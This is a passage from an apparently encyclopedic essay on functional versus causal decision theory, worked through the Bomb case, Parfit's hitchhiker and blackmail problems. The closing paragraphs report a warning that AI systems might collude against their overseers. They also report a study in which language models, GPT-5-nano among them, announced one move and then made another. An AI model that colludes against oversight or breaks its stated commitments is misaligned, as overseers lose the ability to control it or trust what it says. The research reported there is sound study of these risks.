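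Demski also describes the difference in terms of game theory. A strategy is subgame-optimal if it is best from every point the game could reach, including points that the strategy makes unlikely. CDT's advice in Bomb is subgame-optimal, but updateless theories do not require subgame-optimality.

### How rarely it happens

Another reply is that an agent who would take Left will practically never see the bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), written in answer to MacAskill, makes this argument. If an agent with this policy had played Bomb once a second since the Big Bang, the chance that he would ever have seen a bomb would be less than one in two million.

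The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, answers that the rarity of the case doesn't matter. A decision theory is supposed to identify the rational act in every situation, so one wrong answer is enough to refute it. This standard is demanding, but philosophers usually apply it to theories of rationality. It doesn't require the acts a theory recommends to turn out well every time. An agent who takes a good bet and loses isn't irrational, because he didn't know the result when he took it, whereas the agent in Bomb knows the result when he chooses.

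The empty box also can't be dismissed as rare when the predictor is poor. Suppose she is right only 51% of the time. An agent who would leave the thousand on seeing an empty box, and take both boxes otherwise, averages $510,510. One who always takes both averages $491,000. The first policy is still better, but 49 out of every 100 agents who follow it get nothing, although each could have taken $1,000.

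Because the situation in Bomb is so rare, an agent who intends to take Left and then sees a bomb has good reason to suspect that the predictor is broken or that someone has lied to him about her accuracy. Suppose he initially thought there was a 1 in 100,000 chance that Left would contain a bomb whatever he was disposed to do. Then the policy of taking Left carries about that risk of death, and it is worth adopting only if he considers burning to death less bad than losing $10 million. Most people would presumably plan to take Right, and FDT would recommend that they do. A real follower of FDT is therefore unlikely to burn himself to death. MacAskill's agent does so only because the story stipulates that he fully trusts the predictor's record.

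### What the note changes

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. Suppose he sees an empty Left box. He takes it, so the predictor learns nothing about what he would do if it contained a bomb. A policy-level agent then expects to lose almost nothing by planning to take Right if he ever sees a bomb. A commenter on the critique points out that in this version an updateless agent pays the $100 and lives, which doesn't conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs.

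The agent can also respond to the note. A comment on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a post that defends FDT against MacAskill, lists three things the agent might find: no note, a note reporting that the predictor predicted Left, or a note reporting that she predicted Right. In each case he can take either box, so there are eight policies rather than two. One is to always do the opposite of what the note reports. If the predictor left everyone a note that truthfully reported her prediction, she would be wrong about every agent with that policy, so she could not keep her error rate to one in 10²⁴.

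The predictor could keep her record if truthful notes were extremely rare, because her forecast would then be almost entirely about what the agent does when there is no note. According to the comment, the agent's best policy would be to take Left if he finds no note and Right if a sufficiently trustworthy note reports a bomb. MacAskill would not object to that policy.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), which also proposes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, repairs the story with a version called Bomb\*. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a live bomb in Left. She puts one there only if she expects him to take Right. The $100 cost of taking Right is replaced by a glitter bomb that will take him hours to clean up. There is no note and no mention of her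 simulating anyone. If the agent would accept one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death to save himself the cleaning, his best policy is to take Left even when he sees a bomb in it. The objection about the note is therefore right about MacAskill's wording but doesn't refute his main point.

### Whether the agent is the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the agent in Bomb who takes Left knows he will burn, arguing that he can't tell whether he is real or simulated. If he is simulated, taking Left means the real Left box will be empty and the real agent will save $100. The post compares him to a man who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. The man can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average, and there is no point in asking what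 he should do if the coin landed tails, because he can't tell whether it did.

If the post is right, the agent isn't certain what will happen when he takes Left, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to him. This would make Bomb a poor counterexample, but it wouldn't show that anything is wrong with the principle.

As with the full box, the reply fails if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. One commenter on the post supposes that she carefully studied the agent's brain instead, and FDT still seems to recommend Left. Bentham's Bulldog adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so any conscious agent knows he is real. A defender might doubt that an unconscious process could predict a conscious agent so well, but Bomb\* doesn't stipulate a simulation.

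Even an agent who thinks he may be simulated doesn't always have reason to take Left. If he expects to take Right, he expects to see a bomb both in the simulation and in reality, so he should think it about as likely as not that this bomb is real. Taking Left gives him an even chance of burning to death, while taking Right costs $100 in either case. If he reasons causally, he takes Right as long as he considers burning to death worse than losing $200. Only an agent who already expects to take Left can be almost certain that he is the simulation.

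As with the full box, the reply also fails if a simulated agent would care only about himself. A commenter on MacAskill's critique notes that updateless decision theory cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and doesn't single out one person in a history as "me". If people are selfish in this way, a theory of rational choice for people should presumably accommodate it.

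### Belief and choice

A follower of FDT who sees a bomb believes it is there as firmly as anyone else would, and he expects to burn if he takes Left. Suppose a machine offers him a bet at even odds that the bomb is real, and the predictor took no account of how he would respond to the bet. He accepts, because the policy of accepting such bets on seeing a bomb wins whenever he uses it. Vaniver admits to having at first misread the word "updateless" as advice to take no input from one's environment.

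In Bomb, an agent who chooses at the policy level uses the sight of the bomb to decide which part of his policy applies, but he ignores it when he ranks his options, as he does with the full box in Transparent Newcomb. He is as sure that the bomb is there as an agent who conditions on seeing it, but when he evaluates taking Left, he gives death a weight of 10⁻²⁴, while the other agent gives it a weight of one.

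Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agent ranks acts in this way, "even if that means imagining worlds in which her observations were different", and accept that she may do badly in the world she actually observes. So critics are right that a follower of FDT doesn't use all of her evidence to judge how good her options are, but wrong if they claim that she ignores evidence in forming beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog considers this way of judging options irrational, because the agent knows when she chooses that taking Left will not benefit her. A defender has to say that, in choosing, the agent needs the evidence only to identify which part of her policy applies.

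Defenders of FDT don't always separate what the agent should believe from what he should choose. In a 2026 exchange in the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, one commenter objects to the post's description of FDT as changing the past. The commenter holds that the agent's decision changes nothing he has seen, but determines that the situation with the bomb had a negligible probability all along. The post's author replies that this implies that what the agent sees is almost certainly not real. That would be a claim about what to believe, and the agent in the story has every reason to trust what he sees. FDT is easier to defend if one grants that the bomb is real and denies that its presence should change how the agent ranks the two boxes.

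### From the hitchhiker to the bomb

Several commenters on MacAskill's critique point out that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Once in the city, the traveller is certain of both outcomes, and paying leaves him $1,000 worse off. MacAskill can accept this, because his view implies the traveller should keep the money. But anyone who would pay the driver and refuse to take the bomb needs a principle other than Guaranteed Payoffs to explain the difference.

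It can't just be that the agent in Bomb loses more. In another case from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes the agent only if she expects him to cut off his own leg thirty years after waking, a painful act that will do him no good. FDT recommends that he cut it off when the time comes. This is the hitchhiker problem with a greater sacrifice and a longer wait. If the predictor is equally accurate about people who would refuse, cutting off the leg is the better policy as long as losing it is less than about 99.9% as bad as never waking up. Bentham's Bulldog thinks cutting it off would be crazy, since the agent is already awake and nothing he does to his leg can make that any more likely.

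The cases also differ in what the agent has learned by the time he has to make the sacrifice:

| Case | What he sees | What he ends up with if he makes the sacrifice | What usually happens to agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | He has reached the city | His life, less $1,000 | They die in the desert |
| Full box | A million in box B | $1,000,000 | They get $1,000 |
| Leg | He is awake | A waking life without the leg | They never wake up |
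| Empty box | Nothing in box B | $0 | They get $1,000 |
| Bomb | A bomb in Left | A slow death | They pay $100 |

The traveller, the player with a full box and the man with the saw have already received what their policy was meant to get them, and even after the sacrifice they are better off than people who would refuse usually are. The player with an empty box and the agent facing the bomb can see that their policy has failed, and the sacrifice leaves them worse off than people who would refuse usually are. Gauthier's later test captures this difference in kind, since he would have people honour a commitment only if they end up better off than they would have been without it. Parfit's original fatal threat falls into the second group, with Bomb.

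This difference plays no part in the main arguments on either side. Guaranteed Payoffs rules out the sacrifice in all five cases, and the calculation in advance favours it in all five. Someone who wants to pay the driver but avoid the bomb could adopt Gauthier's test instead. He would still have to cut off his leg, and he would pay $100 in Bomb, a small loss. He would lose far more in the empty-box case, because he would take the thousand on seeing box B empty. The predictor would therefore nearly always leave it empty, and he would average $11,000 instead of $990,990.

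Whether he should accept that loss depends on why he leaves the thousand when box B is full. If he leaves it because agents who would do so get richer on average, he has the same reason to leave it when box B is empty. But he may leave it because the policy has made him a millionaire and he is willing to give up the thousand in return. That reason doesn't apply when box B is empty, because the policy has brought him nothing.

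## What kind of trustworthiness this is

A traveller who pays the driver has been reliable once, whatever his reason, but his reason determines whether he would also pay the next driver. A traveller who chooses by ranking policies pays if (r₁ − r₀) × V > r₁ × c, where r₁ is the chance that the driver rescues someone who would pay, r₀ is the chance that the driver rescues someone who would refuse, V is the value of the rescue, and c is the price. This condition does not depend on promises, gratitude or what the driver deserves.

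### Four drivers

Solving the condition for c gives the highest price at which paying is still the better policy:

Highest price = V × (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

With V at $1,000,000, four different drivers can expect very different treatment:

| Driver | r₁ | r₀ | Highest price he will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads faces accurately | 0.99 | 0.01 | $989,899 |
| Reads faces poorly | 0.51 | 0.49 | $39,216 |
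| Rescues everybody out of kindness | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 |

If each of them asks for $1,000, he pays only the first two. A policy of paying the kind driver gains him nothing, because she would have rescued him anyway. He doesn't pay her even though he owes her his life as much as he owes it to the accurate driver, and may have made her the same promise.

The relevant figures are the traveller's own estimates, so a kind driver can still get paid if she hides her kindness. If he can't tell kind drivers from accurate ones and never finds out which kind he met, he needs a single policy for both. Paying is the better policy as long as slightly more than one driver in a thousand reads faces accurately. In practice, people rarely know why a stranger helped them, so a policy-level traveller might keep most of his promises, but he would stop paying kind drivers if he could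 identify them.

A driver therefore has to keep checking whether travellers will pay, even if they always have. Suppose everyone on her road ranks policies, and every traveller she has picked up has paid. She might conclude that she no longer needs to study faces and start picking up everybody. Once travellers know this, r₁ and r₀ are equal, so they stop paying. She could safely stop studying faces if travellers kept promises for their own sake.

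In an intermediate case, a driver picks up everybody because she has heard that travellers generally pay. She isn't reading this traveller's face, but if most travellers refused to pay, she would eventually hear of it and drive past. If a follower of FDT thinks many other travellers reason as he does, then when he imagines refusing, he imagines them refusing too, which lowers r₀. If he thinks few of them do, r₀ stays close to r₁ and he keeps his money.

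### The price of being reliable

The accurate driver could charge more than $1,000, up to about $989,900. At that price, a traveller who would pay does no better on average than one who would refuse. The payer has a 99% chance of a rescue worth about $10,100 to him after paying, and the refuser has a 1% chance of a free rescue worth $1,000,000, so each gets $10,000 on average.

A less reliable traveller may get better terms. Suppose a follower of CDT would rather lose $200 than break his word. A driver who predicts accurately can see that he would pay $199 but not $201. If the trip costs her $5 in petrol, her best offer is to take him for just under $200, which is a tiny fraction of what his life is worth to him. She can charge the policy-level traveller almost five thousand times as much for the same ride. But if she won't stop for less than $1,000, she will rescue only the policy-level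 traveller, and the follower of CDT will die.

The payment condition treats the price as given. If the driver sets her price by predicting what the traveller would pay, the traveller can also compare policies of refusing high prices. Suppose he would pay any price up to $50 but no more. If the driver predicts this and would make the trip for anything over $5, her best price is $50. If she would rather rescue him for nothing than let him die, he could refuse to pay anything and still be rescued.

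Such a policy is dangerous when he doesn't know the lowest price she would accept. Suppose that price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100,000, and that she foresees his limit perfectly and charges exactly that if it meets her minimum. Lowering his limit from $100,000 to $99,000 saves him $1,000 if she rescues him, but it adds a 1% chance that she leaves him to die, an expected loss of about $9,000. He should therefore be willing to pay the full $100,000 unless he knows much more about what she would accept.

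The driver can adopt a policy too. She might resolve to leave behind any hitchhiker who won't pay $900,000, whatever limit he has set. If he has resolved never to pay more than $50, he dies and she gets nothing. Each would like the other to give way, and the payment condition doesn't settle who should.

### Refusing threats

A driver who would otherwise have gone past is offering the traveller a benefit, while one who would have rescued him for nothing but says she will leave him unless he pays is making a threat. Policy-level choice can favour paying the first driver and refusing the second, because a policy of refusing threats makes the second more likely to rescue him for free.

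Yudkowsky and Soares work through a purer example, the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She doesn't want to be ruined, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving her letter.

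Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay once the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. These agents would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An agent who follows FDT refuses without having to bind herself, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends her the letter.

If the blackmailer makes mistakes, the calculation resembles the one for the driver. Let b₁ be the chance that she blackmails someone who would pay, and b₀ the chance that she blackmails someone who would refuse. Refusing is the better policy if:

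b₀ × $1,000,000 < b₁ × $1,000

If she always blackmails those who would pay, the agent refuses as long as she wrongly expects payment from a refuser less than 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. They add that the agent pays if the rate is "0.011%", apparently a slip for 0.11%. A refuser loses $1,100 on average at 0.11%, but only $110 at 0.011%, so the agent would still refuse at the printed rate.

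Refusing blackmail requires a much more accurate predictor than paying the driver does in the hitchhiker problem. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, paying the driver becomes worthwhile at about 50.03% accuracy, but refusing the blackmailer only at about 99.9%. This is because the traveller gives up $1,000 for a better chance of something worth $1,000,000, whereas the refuser risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990, so a follower of FDT pays. Such a blackmailer could demand up to about $10,100 and still be paid. The man in Schwarz's example can escape ruin for $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, he should refuse on policy-level grounds only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million.

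The policy also fails against a reckless blackmailer, who threatens everybody regardless of what she expects them to do. Then b₁ and b₀ are equal, and the agent pays her $1,000 because refusing wouldn't have kept her away. So he pays the reckless blackmailer but not the careful one, just as he pays the calculating driver but not the kind one. A blackmailer who knows this has a reason to become reckless. If she becomes reckless only because she foresees that he pays reckless blackmailers, he has a reason to refuse them too, but he may not know why she became reckless.

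A person can sometimes profit from an agent's willingness to pay without making any threat. In what Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: when there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, and when there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

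A follower of EDT who receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't prevent or remove termites. If 1% of such houses have them, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. The agent's policy affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites, so followers of FDT and CDT both refuse.

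### Other reasons to pay

Schwarz agrees that people who resist blackmail and cooperate have an advantage, but he would produce such people by changing what they value. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about what happens to others. Someone might also be so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit. CDT then gives him a reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who can see this leaves him alone. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises in worlds like ours. He refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller accounts.

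Caring about the driver may not be enough to make someone pay her. A traveller who values her money exactly as much as his own is indifferent, because she gains what he loses. He has a reason to pay if she needs the money more than he does, or if he also cares about keeping his word. A traveller who would rather lose $5,000 than break a promise pays the accurate driver $1,000. He also pays the kind driver if he promised to, but he wouldn't pay either of them more than $5,000 just to keep his word.

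In the mechanical blackmail, a follower of CDT refuses only if he is so proud that submitting would bother him more than losing a further $999,000. He will then also refuse the reckless blackmailer and be ruined. The policy-level agent avoids that loss because he refuses only when a policy of refusing makes blackmail sufficiently less likely.

Schwarz's proposal is for someone designing an agent or bringing up a child. A selfish man in the desert can't use it unless he can change what he cares about before the driver looks at him. If his values stay as they are, he also can't use it to decide what to do in the city.

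The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, explains why people might come to have such values. In his model, tastes develop according to how well they help people commit to acts that will later seem unattractive. His example is blushing, which may embarrass a liar, but being known to blush is a great advantage when others have to decide whether to trust someone. Parfit's traveller dies because his face shows that he won't pay. If he were someone who would feel too guilty to keep the money, his face would show that instead, and the driver would take him home.

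Frank extended the idea to other emotions in a 1988 book. He argued that guilt can keep someone from cheating when he would gain by it, and that anger can make him punish a cheat even when doing so leaves him worse off (summarized in Collins 2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*). Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes one of Frank's examples, in which two friends consider opening a restaurant. The one who cooks could exaggerate what the food costs, and the one who keeps the accounts could falsify them. If each can tell that the other would feel bad about cheating, they can go into business without constantly checking on each other.

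The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory is a version of Gauthier's constrained maximization, the disposition to keep agreements with people disposed to keep theirs, and that it faces the same objections. How much this weakens Frank's explanation depends on what guilt does. If the guilt would be worse for the traveller than losing $1,000, then under CDT he should already pay, as should anyone who hates breaking a promise that much. If guilt makes him pay even though he would be better off keeping the money and feeling guilty, Parfit's objection to Gauthier applies.

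Reputation gives even a selfish follower of CDT a reason to pay. Suppose that if he cheats this driver, others will hear of it and treat him as someone who refuses to pay. Then even a chance of about one in a thousand of being stranded again makes paying worth $1,000. But this reason disappears if he can break his promise secretly or is sure he will never need another ride.

Enforcement works without anyone making a prediction. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears she will go to the police. She is in the hitchhiker's position, because once free she has no selfish reason to keep her promise of silence. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could inform on the other. Prospect objects that few kidnap victims have done anything as bad as kidnapping.

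A deposit is easier to arrange. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers an agent who puts $1,001 in escrow before looking into the boxes and gets it back only if he takes one box. This works like a contract that penalizes two-boxing, because he is $1 better off leaving the thousand whether box B is full or empty. A stranded traveller could give the driver a watch worth $1,001 to him, which she would return when he pays. She then wouldn't need to read his face to judge whether he would pay.

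### When nobody is predicting

These reasons for paying lead to different behaviour when the driver makes no forecast and nobody else will ever find out what the traveller did:

| Why he pays | Accurate driver | Kind driver he has promised to pay, in secret | Limit on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-level choice | Pays | Keeps the money | What the better chance of rescue is worth |
| He values keeping his word | Pays | Pays | What keeping his word is worth to him |
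| Guilt | Pays | Pays, if he would feel guilty | How bad the guilt would be |
| Reputation | Pays, if others will hear | Keeps the money | What later dealings are worth |
| Enforcement | Pays | Pays, if she holds a deposit | The size of the penalty |

A selfish policy-level traveller is thus more dependable than a selfish follower of CDT, but only towards people whose treatment of him depends on what he would do. They can rely on him without witnesses, a contract or future dealings. He treats everyone else as any other selfish person would. If he is also honest or fond of the driver, he has further reasons to pay, but a follower of CDT would act on those reasons too.

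The value of this kind of reliability depends on how often others can foresee an agent's choices. MacDermott and colleagues note that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, but they expect AI systems to do so more often, because other agents can copy or inspect the systems' source code or the numerical weights that determine their behaviour. This could help such systems trust one another, but MacDermott and colleagues also warn that systems able to cooperate where followers of CDT would not might collude against the people overseeing them. Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe have several of them police one another, in the hope that they won't collude.

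Researchers have tested language models on related questions, though not on whether they would pay the driver. DTBench, a benchmark described by the research organisation Epoch AI, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers about Newcomb-like problems and 130 about a model's own attitudes, but Epoch AI gives no separate results for the hitchhiker or the transparent boxes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT correct after training that rewarded defection in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Endorsing a theory is different from keeping a promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examines promise-keeping in games where models announce a move before making it. In one game with a shared fish stock, GPT-5-nano announced that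 it would catch one fish and then caught five. In 4,724 of 8,815 cases where models broke their word, they chose their move without referring to what they had announced.
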